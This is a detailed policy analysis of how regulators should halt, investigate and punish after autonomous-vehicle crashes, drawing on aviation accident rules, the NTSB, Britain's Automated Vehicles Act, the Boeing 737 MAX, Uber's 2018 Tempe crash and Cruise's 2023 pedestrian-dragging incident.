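A suspension gives a company a reason to explain what happened only while it expects to operate again, and every month without fares makes that less likely. Once the owner has decided to close the company, it no longer needs the permit, but a frank account could still help anyone suing it. A regulator that insists on a full explanation before lifting a suspension could therefore see the company close without giving one.

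A company can also leave the state, and then it no longer needs to satisfy the state's regulator. The DMV revoked and restored Pony.ai's permit, then suspended and restored it again, after which the company moved its operations out of California. The Assembly paper doesn't give a reason for the move, and Pony.ai had already fixed the rounding fault.

Supporters of halts can reply that few halts need to be so complete. Waymo lost access to freeways but still gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets, so it has both the income and the motive to satisfy the DMV. Information may also come out early. Cruise released the law firm's report about three months after its suspension, most of a year before General Motors gave up on the robotaxi service. If a company stops cooperating, the government can force it to. The Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security subpoena documents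 and testimony, and NHTSA can still penalize false reports filed under earlier versions of its order.

Legal compulsion is better at recovering records than expertise. Investigators can subpoena an engineer to testify, but they can't reassemble her old team to work out why the car did what it did. Fines also put little pressure on a company that is already insolvent. The reply is therefore least convincing when a small company with one product is under a full suspension and has no clear way to get it lifted.

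Clear conditions for lifting a halt matter a great deal because they give the company something to work toward. California's rules include such conditions. The Kill Switch Act sets deadlines for challenging an order but doesn't specify what a company would have to prove to get its model running again.

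## The view that stopping, investigating and punishing should be separated

Supporters of the third view think a regulator should be free to stop a dangerous system at once, even on weak evidence, because it can lift a mistaken halt later. A separate body with no power to punish would then look for the cause, under rules that protect what witnesses tell it. A regulator or court would decide any punishment, based on what people did rather than how much harm followed.

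Supporters of separating stopping, investigating and punishing argue that each job needs different evidence. Reasonable suspicion is enough to take a fleet of self-driving cars off the road for a week. Investigators want all the information they can get, including guesses and embarrassing admissions. A criminal court needs proof, and the accused may stay silent. If one official does all three jobs, an engineer who explains her mistake to the investigator is also confessing to her prosecutor. A regulator that investigates a crash involving a system it approved also has a reason to overlook its own errors.

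The AI Kill Switch Act would give all three jobs to the Department of Homeland Security. Aviation has kept them separate the longest.

### How an air accident investigation runs

The international rules come from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, in Annex 13 to the 1944 treaty on international flight. The sole objective of an investigation under Annex 13 is to prevent accidents, and it must be separate from any proceedings to apportion blame or liability. After a crash, the process is roughly this:

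1. The country where the aircraft crashed secures the wreckage and recorders and opens an investigation. Its investigators must be independent of its aviation regulator.
2. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative. The airline and the manufacturer can propose technical advisers to go with them.
3. Investigators get unrestricted access to the evidence. If a court also wants the flight recorder, one of its officials can carry the device to the laboratory, so the court keeps custody while the investigators read the data.
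4. Investigators recommend urgent safety measures as soon as they see the need. After an accident that draws heavy public attention, they should publish the established facts within 30 days.
5. They send a draft report to the countries involved for comment and publish the final report, if possible within twelve months. A country that receives a recommendation has 90 days to say what it will do about it.

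In this process, investigators can only make recommendations, and the regulator decides whether to ground an aircraft. Annex 13 also covers "serious incidents", which differ from accidents only in their result, so countries must investigate some near misses.

### Who gets to see a witness's statement

Annex 13 protects cockpit voice recordings no matter who holds them. It also protects several kinds of records once investigators have them, including witness statements, medical details, the investigators' analysis and the draft report. Flight data recorder readings don't get this protection, and the final report is public.

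The protection can give way. Each country designates an authority, often a court, to decide whether the benefit of releasing a record outweighs the likely damage to this investigation and future ones. ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) explains how to apply this "balancing test". Annex 13 doesn't cover cars, but suppose it did, and that the engineer who changed the robotaxi's braking software told investigators she had skipped the simulated night drive. A prosecutor asks for her statement. The authority would go through these steps:

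- It identifies the public interest behind the request, which here is the administration of justice.
- It checks that the record is protected. A statement to investigators is.
- It sends the prosecutor to the original source if there is one. The company's own release log may show that nobody ran the test.
- It asks whether the court could settle a disputed and important fact without the statement. The log may show that she skipped the test, but probably not whether she had already read the near-miss report about a cyclist in the dark.
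- If the court does need the statement, the authority weighs release against protection. It considers whether she consents, whether a summary would do, whether the court can limit further use, and whether the record suggests gross negligence, willful misconduct or criminal intent.

The last of those considerations resembles the distinction made in a just culture, in that somebody who made an honest mistake has a better chance of keeping her statement private than somebody who was reckless. But that consideration also means that an investigator can't honestly promise her, before she talks, that no prosecutor will ever read her statement.

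### The NTSB

The NTSB (2021) describes its investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties". It can subpoena witnesses and records, but it can't suspend a permit, order a recall or fine a company for causing a crash. Its investigations take priority over those of other federal agencies, except in cases of suspected crime. It alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence. Other agencies can run their own inquiries but don't help decide the probable cause.

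The NTSB doesn't employ an expert on every machine, so it brings in the companies involved as "parties". A party must have had employees, products or activities involved in the accident and must be able to supply qualified technical staff. It can't send lawyers or anyone who represents claimants or insurers, and where possible it should not send people who were directly involved. If it reviews its own procedures after the accident, it must give the NTSB the findings. Its representatives sign a form agreeing not to withhold relevant information, and a company that breaks the rules can lose its party status.

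Companies have some reason to accept these terms, because section 1154(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 49* bars any part of an NTSB Board report on an accident from being used as evidence in a civil action for damages arising from it. The NTSB (2014) defines a Board report as the one that contains its determinations, including the probable cause. But there is "no statutory bar" to using the investigators' factual reports in court, according to an NTSB rule quoted by Alan Armstrong Law, an aviation law practice. A victim's lawyer can therefore show the jury how fast the vehicle was going and when it braked, but has to find another expert to explain why it crashed.

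A separate rule covers cockpit recordings and recordings from voice and video recorders in surface vehicles. A judge can let a party have an unpublished recording after reviewing it in private and deciding that the party can't get a fair trial without it. The judge must then restrict the recording's use to that case.

Section 1154(b) applies only to damages suits, so a regulator can read an NTSB report and suspend a permit the next day, and it should if the report describes a continuing danger. This limits how much the design can encourage candor from a robotaxi company, which may fear a suspension more than a lawsuit. The NTSB nevertheless investigated Uber's 2018 crash under this rule and published a report critical of the company.

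### Britain's inspectors for driverless cars

The United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) applies the aviation model to self-driving cars. It requires the transport secretary to appoint inspectors whose main purpose is to identify, understand and reduce the risks of authorized automated vehicles. That purpose does not include establishing blame or liability. Police officers and vehicle examiners have a separate power to seize a car that appears dangerous, and another part of the Act allows the government to fine companies.

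The inspectors can investigate near misses as well as incidents that caused damage. They can require anyone to hand over information or leave evidence untouched. With a warrant, or without one in urgent cases, they can enter premises, search computers and seize equipment. Obstructing them or knowingly giving them false information can lead to two years in prison. They can also require the police to let them interview a witness first, including a suspect.

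An inspector's report may contain findings from which a reader could infer blame, but it must not express an opinion on blame. This is a sensible compromise, because a finding such as "the company had disabled the emergency brake" is both an explanation and an accusation. An inspector also commits an offense by disclosing information, or using it for another purpose, without legal authority.

The main gap is that the Act leaves it to later regulations whether a court can admit an inspector's report or the information behind it. Inspectors will be able to compel an engineer to answer, so she needs to know whether a prosecutor could use her answers. ICAO's manual treats compelled information as highly sensitive because using it may conflict with the right not to incriminate oneself. The Act's chapter on inspectors also has no equivalent of ICAO's independence rule. The inspectors are civil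 servants who report to the transport secretary, whose department also regulates the vehicles.

The inspectors do not appear to be at work yet. An undated official copy of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* marks the section on their purpose as "prospective", meaning not in force. According to *Beyond the green light*, by the law firm Shoosmiths, the government was still asking what skills and resources inspectors would need and how to balance openness against commercial secrecy. PACTS, a British transport safety body, lists several sets of regulations still to come.

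### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor activated a flight-control program called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, before either investigation had finished. Other countries had already done so. The FAA lifted the order 20 months later, after Boeing had redesigned the software and the FAA had approved new pilot training.

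Indonesia and Ethiopia investigated the crashes, with the NTSB representing the United States and Boeing supplying technical advice. American prosecutors separately charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the FAA, because two of its pilots had misled the agency about MCAS. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, and the prosecutors deferred the case. The charge concerned the deception rather than the crashes, much as the third view recommends.

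The grounding didn't prevent learning. Investigators found that Boeing had let MCAS depend on one sensor and had assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct a malfunction. The redesigned software compares readings from two sensors. In September 2019, while the aircraft was still grounded, the NTSB recommended that the FAA make other airliner manufacturers check their own assumptions about how pilots respond. So Boeing's competitors could learn from the investigation before the 737 MAX carried passengers again. But Boeing had thousands of orders for the 737 MAX and good reason to keep the engineers who could fix it. A robotaxi company with little revenue may not keep its engineers through a 20-month shutdown.

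The separation failed in several places, most seriously before the grounding. After the Indonesian crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and told airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX itself and had delegated much of that work to Boeing employees, so it was poorly placed to judge whether its approval had been a mistake. Separating the investigators from the regulator did not help, because the agency that had approved the aircraft still held the power to ground it.

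The investigation of the second crash also went badly. Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, more than three and a half years after the accident. The NTSB complained that the Ethiopian investigators had left out its comments, which Annex 13 requires a country to include or append. The two sides disagreed about why the sensor had failed and how much the crew's actions mattered.

The effort to punish was slow and mostly failed. A jury acquitted the only Boeing employee prosecutors charged. In November 2025 a judge dropped the criminal case against the company at the Justice Department's request, though he disagreed with the decision (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*). People who accept no-blame investigations because they expect someone else to hold the company to account could reasonably feel let down.

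### When courts want the evidence

Critics point out that the protection depends on the courts. In New Zealand, prosecutors obtained the cockpit recording from the 1995 crash. In Rogers v Hoyle (2013), an English case cited in ICAO's manual, the High Court let a bereaved family use an air accident report in their claim against a pilot. If Britain's regulations don't address the matter, a court could well treat a report on a driverless car the same way. Many countries also lack the basic law. An ICAO presentation hosted by SKYbrary (2020) put worldwide implementation of legal protection for cockpit recordings at 48.91 percent.

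Governments can also interfere with investigations. In March 2026 ICAO acknowledged that some countries had stopped investigations or transferred them to other organizations, so the final reports came late or never. It has strengthened Annex 13 in response, but the changes don't apply until November 2028, and some, such as inviting outside observers, are optional.

Supporters reply that a legislature can close most of these gaps by writing the protection into law, as Congress did with section 1154(b). Even that protection is imperfect, since Alan Armstrong Law notes that an American appeals court has used language that conflicts with the statute. The more persuasive reply is that witnesses probably compare their risks. An engineer who would refuse to talk to a prosecutor may still talk to an investigator, even though a court might one day release the investigator's notes.

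### What victims may lose

Section 1154(b) can prevent a bereaved family from using in court the most authoritative account of why their relative died. The usual reply is that the family loses only the conclusions. They can still use the factual reports, demand records from the company and hire their own experts. ICAO wants investigators to keep copies rather than originals where possible, so that others can still get the originals from their source.

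The lawsuits over the Ethiopian crash show that families can win large sums in a system that protects investigations. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports one such award by a federal jury. But Boeing had already accepted liability for compensating the families, so they didn't have to prove what caused the crash.

The reply is weaker for AI systems. An independent expert can learn a good deal from an airliner's recorded speed and altitude, but to explain why a robotaxi mistook a cyclist for a shadow, she may need to replay the incident on the company's own software. The company has good reason to refuse, and if it has closed, there may be nobody to ask. A court could order a company to give her supervised access to the version involved in the incident, but only if somebody has preserved it.

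### Depending on the company's experts

The NTSB's party system lets a company help investigate its own product. The company's engineers know which explanations would be expensive for the company, and they may steer the NTSB toward less expensive ones without lying. The families' lawyers can't take part in the investigation, so they can't challenge the engineers there.

The NTSB argues in its defense that it controls the tests, writes the conclusions and can expel a party. It imposed a similar sanction on Boeing in 2024. After Boeing talked to journalists about an unfinished investigation of a different 737 MAX accident, the NTSB cut off the company's access to the information investigators were gathering. Parties also check one another. After an airline crash, the manufacturer may suspect the maintenance crew, the airline may suspect the design, and the pilots' union will scrutinize both.

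A robotaxi company often writes the software, runs the fleet and stores the logs itself, so there may be no one else who knows enough to contradict it. The NTSB could compensate by hiring engineers from rival companies or universities, although they would need time to learn the system. The threat of expulsion also works only on a company that wants to take part, and a company that has closed its program may not want to.

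## Uber's program after the Tempe death of 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars was driving itself along a road in Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 mph. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Uber stopped its tests the next day, but it kept developing self-driving cars for more than two and a half years before it sold the business. The effects of the halt on the program can therefore be examined separately from those of Uber's exit.

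### Why the car didn't stop

The car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. Full braking would have stopped it in about two seconds. The NTSB used the car's data to work out what the software did instead.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
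| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Alternately not moving and traveling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second delay on braking begins |
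| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ends; car sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

The software predicted where an object would go by combining its past positions with a likely goal, such as following a traffic lane. But it discarded those positions each time it reclassified the object, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object with no known speed. When it kept one classification long enough to predict her movement, it assumed she would travel with the traffic in the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber hadn't designed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside crosswalks.

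Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before braking in any emergency that called for a deceleration above 7 meters per second squared, in case of a false alarm. The car covered nearly 19 meters in that second. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash altogether, which was no longer possible. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during self-driving because its radars and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its factory system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

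The design relied on the operator to take over. For about a third of the time the car was moving, she looked down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show, and she looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to note odd behavior. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars.

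The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by drugs.

Uber's crash records would have given little warning of Herzberg's death. Excluding that crash, they listed 37 crashes and incidents involving cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car, and in two more a passerby had vandalized it. An engineer reading that list could reasonably have concluded that other drivers were the main problem.

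### The halts and the sale

Uber stopped all its road tests in the United States and Canada on March 19. A week later Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended its testing in the state. Korosec (2018), in *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona's Governor*, pointed out that this was surprising because Ducey had favored light regulation to attract technology companies. Uber's California permit expired on March 31, and according to Auto Rental News the company didn't try to renew it. CNN (2018) reported that on May 23 Uber closed its Arizona operation for good and laid off 300 people there, most of them vehicle operators.

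Arizona's suspension applied only in that state and began after Uber had already parked its cars. Uber itself then closed its Arizona program. Arizona had no application process for companies testing with an operator in the car, so Uber had no obvious way to show the state that it had fixed the problem. Pennsylvania created a review process in July 2018, and Uber resumed testing there, in Pittsburgh, on December 20. The contrast fits the argument that companies need clear conditions for lifting a halt, although Uber's self-driving unit was based in Pittsburgh and would probably have restarted there anyway.

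When Uber restarted, it put two people in each car and drove a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. The program was still confined to that loop in November 2019, so the halt held it back for much longer than the nine months the cars were off the road.

On December 7, 2020, Uber announced that it was selling the unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, to Aurora, a rival developer. No regulator had ordered Uber to leave the business. Self-driving development was expensive, and the pandemic had cut demand for Uber's rides. The crash surely made the program harder to defend inside the company, but it is hard to say how much it contributed to a sale announced nearly two years after testing resumed.

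### What Uber learned while its cars were parked

The recorded data from the crash survived the halt. NTSB investigators compared Uber's logs with those from Volvo's factory-fitted modules and found that they agreed. Uber also used its records to simulate the crash with software from September 2018. In the simulation, the new version recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 meters away, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber was evaluating its own software, and the simulation wasn't a strict replay because that software had changed, but it shows that months into the halt the company still had the records and people who could use them.

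Uber's engineers fixed most of what had gone wrong. The software now kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross in the middle of a block. The engineers removed the one-second delay in stages and let the car brake hard even when that would only make a crash less severe. Uber had treated radar interference as a reason to do without Volvo's emergency braking, but within nine months of parking the cars, the engineers had changed the frequency of Uber's radars so that Volvo's system could stay on.

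Uber also changed how it managed safety. It carried out an internal review, commissioned an external one, and hired former NTSB chair Christopher Hart to advise it on safety culture, according to Fronteras Desk's *Uber Shutting Down Self-Driving Operations In Arizona*. At the time of the crash, Uber had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager. It later set up a separate department under an experienced safety manager and installed cameras that sounded a chime when an operator looked away from the road for several seconds. It also began to build a safety management system, a formal way of finding and controlling risks and checking that the controls work. Airlines have long used such systems, and Uber hired someone from aviation safety to lead the work.

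All this counts against the strong claim that a shutdown destroys knowledge. The halt seems to have given engineers time to fix problems the company had tolerated while it was adding cars. But Uber was a favorable case, because it had a large business to pay the engineers' salaries and had said from early on that it meant to return.

Some evidence was missing for reasons unrelated to the halt. Uber's policy required a drug test after a crash, but the supervisor who came to the scene never asked the operator to take one. The company also couldn't document how often managers had checked videos of operators at work, because it kept a record only when a check found a violation.

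### What reached everyone else

The NTSB's report on the crash, published in November 2019, explained the software's mistakes in enough detail for engineers at other companies to look for the same ones. Uber had no obvious reason to publish that explanation itself. It did publish a general safety report on November 2, 2018, seven weeks before it resumed testing. Such reports were voluntary under federal policy, and only 16 developers had submitted one by the time the NTSB finished its work, although 62 had permits to test in California alone. Pennsylvania accepted these reports as part of a permit application, so Uber had a practical reason to write one. That supports the claim that a company explains itself more fully when it needs permission to restart.

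The NTSB (2019) sent out six recommendations in December 2019:

- NHTSA should require companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to submit safety reports.
- NHTSA should evaluate those reports and decide whether the companies' safeguards are good enough.
- Arizona should require companies to apply before testing, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators.
- Arizona should have a group of experts review the applications.
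- The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state licensing officials, should tell the states about the crash and encourage them to do the same.
- Uber should finish its safety management system.

NHTSA adopted neither of the recommendations addressed to it. NHTSA (2020) replied in March 2020 that developers did not agree on how to evaluate such reports, and that keeping them voluntary was the quickest way to improve transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider when there was more agreement. NHTSA's list of open NTSB recommendations still includes both. The agency began requiring crash reports in 2021, but the NTSB had wanted the government to examine a company's safeguards during testing, before anyone was hit.

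Uber expected to need until 2024 to finish its safety management system, and it sold its self-driving unit well before then. Arizona had made no changes by November 2019. The NTSB noted that any other developer could still test there as Uber had on the night of the crash.

Pennsylvania acted much sooner than the federal government. Members of the state's task force on self-driving cars told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the testing guidance they issued in July 2018. In it, they asked companies testing above 25 mph to put a second person in the front of the car or give a lone operator extra training. By late 2019 every developer testing in the state was using two people. Permits were voluntary, but all six developers had one. The officials had drawn the lesson about lone operators 16 months before the NTSB published its report, which suggests that the delay in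 federal action had little to do with missing information.

The influence on industry standards is harder to trace. UL 4600, a standard for judging whether a self-driving vehicle is safe enough to put into service, was still in draft when the NTSB described it, and UL published it in April 2020. It explains how to build a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. But it focuses on finished products, and the NTSB didn't expect it to give comprehensive guidance on testing unfinished ones, which is what went wrong in Tempe. The engineering society SAE had already issued guidelines on training and supervising test operators in March 2015, three years before Herzberg died. The industry therefore knew that test operators needed supervision, but nobody required Uber to supervise them well.

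### Where the staff went

When Uber closed its Arizona operation, it laid off test operators and lost what they had learned on the road. Operators in Tempe told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained operators to watch for these pedestrians, but its software had no way to anticipate them. Uber had failed to use the operators' knowledge while it employed them, so that knowledge might have gone unused even if the program had never halted.

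Uber's self-driving unit employed just over 1,000 people at the time of the crash and about 1,200 when Uber sold it in 2020, according to *Uber sells self-driving unit to Aurora, ending a tumultuous era* (Crowe, 2020). So the unit had more than replaced the 300 people it laid off in Arizona. These totals suggest that the halt did not empty the program, but they could hide a lot of turnover and don't show how many of the engineers who had worked on the Tempe software were still there at the sale.

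The sale dispersed more of the staff. Crowe reported on the day of the announcement that all 1,200 employees would transfer to Aurora, which had 600 of its own. Less than two weeks later, McIntyre (2020) reported that Aurora had offered jobs to about 75 percent of them, or roughly 900 people, leaving about 300 without an offer. It is not clear how many accepted. The unit's chief executive, Eric Meyhofer, did not move to Aurora, and neither did the research staff in Toronto, who had 60 days to apply for other jobs at Uber. Raquel Urtasun, the unit's chief scientist, founded her own self-driving company, Waabi, in Toronto the following year.

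Aurora wanted what the team knew. In *Tenacity and Grit* (2020), its chief executive, Chris Urmson, praised the team's ability to "grow from experience", though a buyer would be expected to say this on the day of a purchase. People had also moved between the companies before the sale. The Irish Times' *Uber sells self-driving car division to Aurora Innovation* reports that one of Aurora's founders had come from Uber's unit.

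The expertise may still have lost some of its value for city streets. Aurora had started road tests in Texas that summer, and they focused on long-haul commercial trips rather than complicated urban driving. An engineer who had spent two years teaching a car to expect pedestrians in the middle of a block would have less use for that skill on a highway. Any such loss came from the buyer's choice of business, and a regulator could not have prevented it by going easier on Uber in 2018.

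### The warning before the crash

Five days before Herzberg died, a manager in Uber's testing operations, Robbie Miller, emailed Meyhofer and six other executives and lawyers to say that the program was dangerous. The Information, a technology news site, published the email in December 2018. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that the site had checked Miller's claims with current and former Uber employees.

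Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", because of either the technology or the operators. Corbett quotes his claim that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February. That would be about a dozen cars in one month, while Uber's list of 37 crashes and incidents averages about two a month. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because the list covered only cars in self-driving mode, and Miller may also have been counting scrapes while people were driving.

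He also described near misses. In Pittsburgh, a car had left the road and driven along the sidewalk. In another case, the Uber car avoided a crash only because a driver in the next lane swerved. Uber's list has no category for either event because it covers only collisions and vandalism. Near misses matter because engineers can learn more about the software from a car driving on a sidewalk than from another driver hitting the car's bumper.

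According to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, Miller complained that managers went days or weeks without reviewing the logs of such events. He recommended cutting the fleet by up to 85 percent, stopping tests after every accident and reviewing even minor incidents immediately. He also wanted two operators in each car, according to Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme*. Packt Hub, a software publisher's news site, reports that he thought anyone on the project should be allowed to ground the fleet.

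Accounts differ on whether anyone answered his email. A colleague said that none of the executives or lawyers did. *Self-driving Uber swerved onto Pittsburgh sidewalk just days before fatal crash* (Linder, 2018) reports Uber's statement that a manager had replied and that the company planned to look into his claims. Both accounts could be true if the manager was not one of the seven recipients. Five days was a short time to reorganize a testing program, but an executive who took the email seriously could have parked the cars that afternoon.

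Supporters of halts can fairly cite this episode. No regulator had stopped Uber, and although Miller had warned of the danger by email from inside the company, the people in charge didn't act on it in time. The fatal crash and a nine-month halt led Uber to go back to two operators and introduce "concern reporting", which let any employee report a problem and ask for testing to stop. Uber said its safety review had taken Miller's concerns into account.

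The case also gives critics of punishment some support. Miller resigned three days after sending the email and went to another company, so he had less to lose by being frank than the colleagues who stayed. Some of those colleagues later confirmed his claims to a reporter. But the case offers little evidence that fear of a shutdown had kept them quiet. By Miller's account, the larger problem was that managers didn't read the reports they already had, which is Reason's other explanation for why people stop reporting.

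### The prosecution of the operator

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was the only person prosecutors charged. In March 2019 the Yavapai County attorney, who had taken the case because the county where the crash happened had a conflict of interest, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in August 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash and so avoided a civil trial against them.

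Streaming a television show while supervising a test car looks reckless under the usual categories of a just culture, and Uber's rules made phone use at the wheel a firing offense. Vasquez's lawyers later said she had only been listening to the show. She seems less culpable under the substitution test, which asks whether a comparable person would have done the same. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though it seldom checked. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. The NTSB called long spells of distraction a typical effect of supervising a machine that rarely fails, and Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber had never disciplined her and had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

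The case followed the third view fairly closely. Uber and Arizona stopped the cars, the NTSB investigated without power to punish, and county prosecutors decided whom to charge. Because these roles were separate, the NTSB could explain the company's part in the crash at length, nine months before the grand jury acted. But the only person to face a criminal court was the operator, who had the least power over the program and worked alone because executives had decided she should.

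The threat of prosecution may already have affected what Vasquez told investigators. She told the NTSB that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been looking at the car's control tablet. The tablet's data showed that she hadn't touched it for the last 19 minutes, and streaming records showed that the show had been playing throughout the drive. The police arrived within minutes of the crash, so she had good reason to be afraid, though people also give wrong accounts out of shame or shock. Her account did little damage to the investigation because the car had recorded so much. Investigators would have had more difficulty if the dispute had been over why Uber removed the second operator, because no camera recorded the people making that decision.

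## Cruise after the crash of October 2023

Critics of shutdowns cite Cruise because it laid off about 900 people within three months of a crash and closed a year later, while supporters cite the incomplete account it gave regulators. On October 3, 2023, before the California DMV suspended its permits on October 24, Cruise left the worst part of the crash out of that account.

General Motors bought a majority of Cruise in March 2016, when the startup had about 40 engineers, according to Fortune (2024). Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. In August 2023, after one of its cars collided with a fire truck, injuring a passenger, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet. By October Cruise wanted to expand again, and the DMV's director was due to visit its offices on October 3 to discuss the expansion.

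### The crash

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were crossing Market Street side by side after a red light. A pedestrian had started across the far crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her on its hood and roof for more than a second, and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

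Exponent, the engineering firm Cruise hired, reconstructed what the Cruise car did. The car had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute, and its predicted paths for her and the Nissan pointed to a collision. But the software checked only whether either of them would cross the car's path, not whether they might hit each other. Within a second of the Nissan's impact, the Cruise car began to lose track of her.

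She landed about 21 feet ahead of the Cruise car, which was traveling at 18.4 mph. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only if it had started braking at that moment, 0.78 seconds before impact. The car sent its first braking command half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. A front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped with her underneath.

The software then classified the collision using its latest tracking data. Just before impact, the car's lidar detected only her raised leg, which stuck out toward the next lane, so the software classified the impact as a side collision. Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side collision. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane mislabeled. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car drove off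 again and dragged her some 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. One of its cameras had her legs in view the whole time.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car should have avoided her in the first place. Exponent concluded that the impact may not have been avoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Cruise went further when it released the reports, writing that its car "unavoidably struck her". Koopman objects that the car more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. He also accuses Exponent of switching standards, judging the car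 sometimes as a superhuman driver and sometimes as an immature machine that nobody could expect to cope. Nobody defends the car's second movement, and Exponent itself wrote that an attentive human would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman's later paper, describes the software as having in essence forgotten the pedestrian twice, once after the Nissan hit her and again before the pullover. Uber's software had a related weakness in 2018. It discarded a pedestrian's past positions each time it reclassified her, as the NTSB publicly explained four years before the Cruise crash. The faults differ because Cruise's software lost track of its pedestrian in a violent and unusual collision. But Cruise's engineers could have drawn a general lesson from Tempe, that a car should use the information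 it already has about a person when its sensor data becomes uncertain.

### What Cruise knew by morning

Contractors in Arizona, who monitored the cars and helped them remotely, connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still moving. One later told a Cruise interviewer that "you could see and hear the bumps". A contractor at the scene took more than 100 photographs and videos, some of which showed a trail of blood along the car's path. Yet at 9:49 p.m. Cruise's incident team classed the crash as minor, and did not raise it to the most serious level until 11:31 p.m.

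The complete video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14 a.m. Cruise's system did not notify anyone until it had processed all the car's other data, more than four hours later. Meanwhile Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, worked out from the data sent to Arizona that the car had moved again, and he told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where they discussed the dragging.

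Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that reviewed Cruise's dealings with regulators, found that the company's virtual "war room" had spent most of the night on press coverage. Early reports had blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, and executives were desperate to correct them. Cruise had a written plan for serious incidents, but at least one employee said the team had abandoned it as "too manually intensive". Shortly after noon, safety staff and engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided against it.

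Cruise had failed to share some of the most useful information internally before any regulator reacted to the crash, so a promise of leniency from the DMV would not have fixed the problem. The people who had seen the dragging were contractors, and nobody at headquarters seems to have interviewed the Arizona team until the following week.

### What Cruise told each agency

Cruise planned to play the full video to officials and answer any questions they asked. Its staff said the video would "speak for itself". Wood played it from home over a poor internet connection. The table is based on Quinn Emanuel's account, which draws on Cruise's records and employees.

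| Audience | What Cruise presented on October 3 | When Cruise disclosed the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | Full video, with connection problems | Did not raise it at the meeting |
| NHTSA | A video that kept cutting out, then the full video by upload that afternoon | Omitted it from two written reports; included the car's pulling her forward in a third, in early November |
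| California DMV and Highway Patrol | A video, though the two sides dispute which one and how much of it played | Uploaded the full video on October 13 |
| San Francisco transport, police and fire officials | Full video, several times, without problems | Confirmed it when officials noticed and asked |
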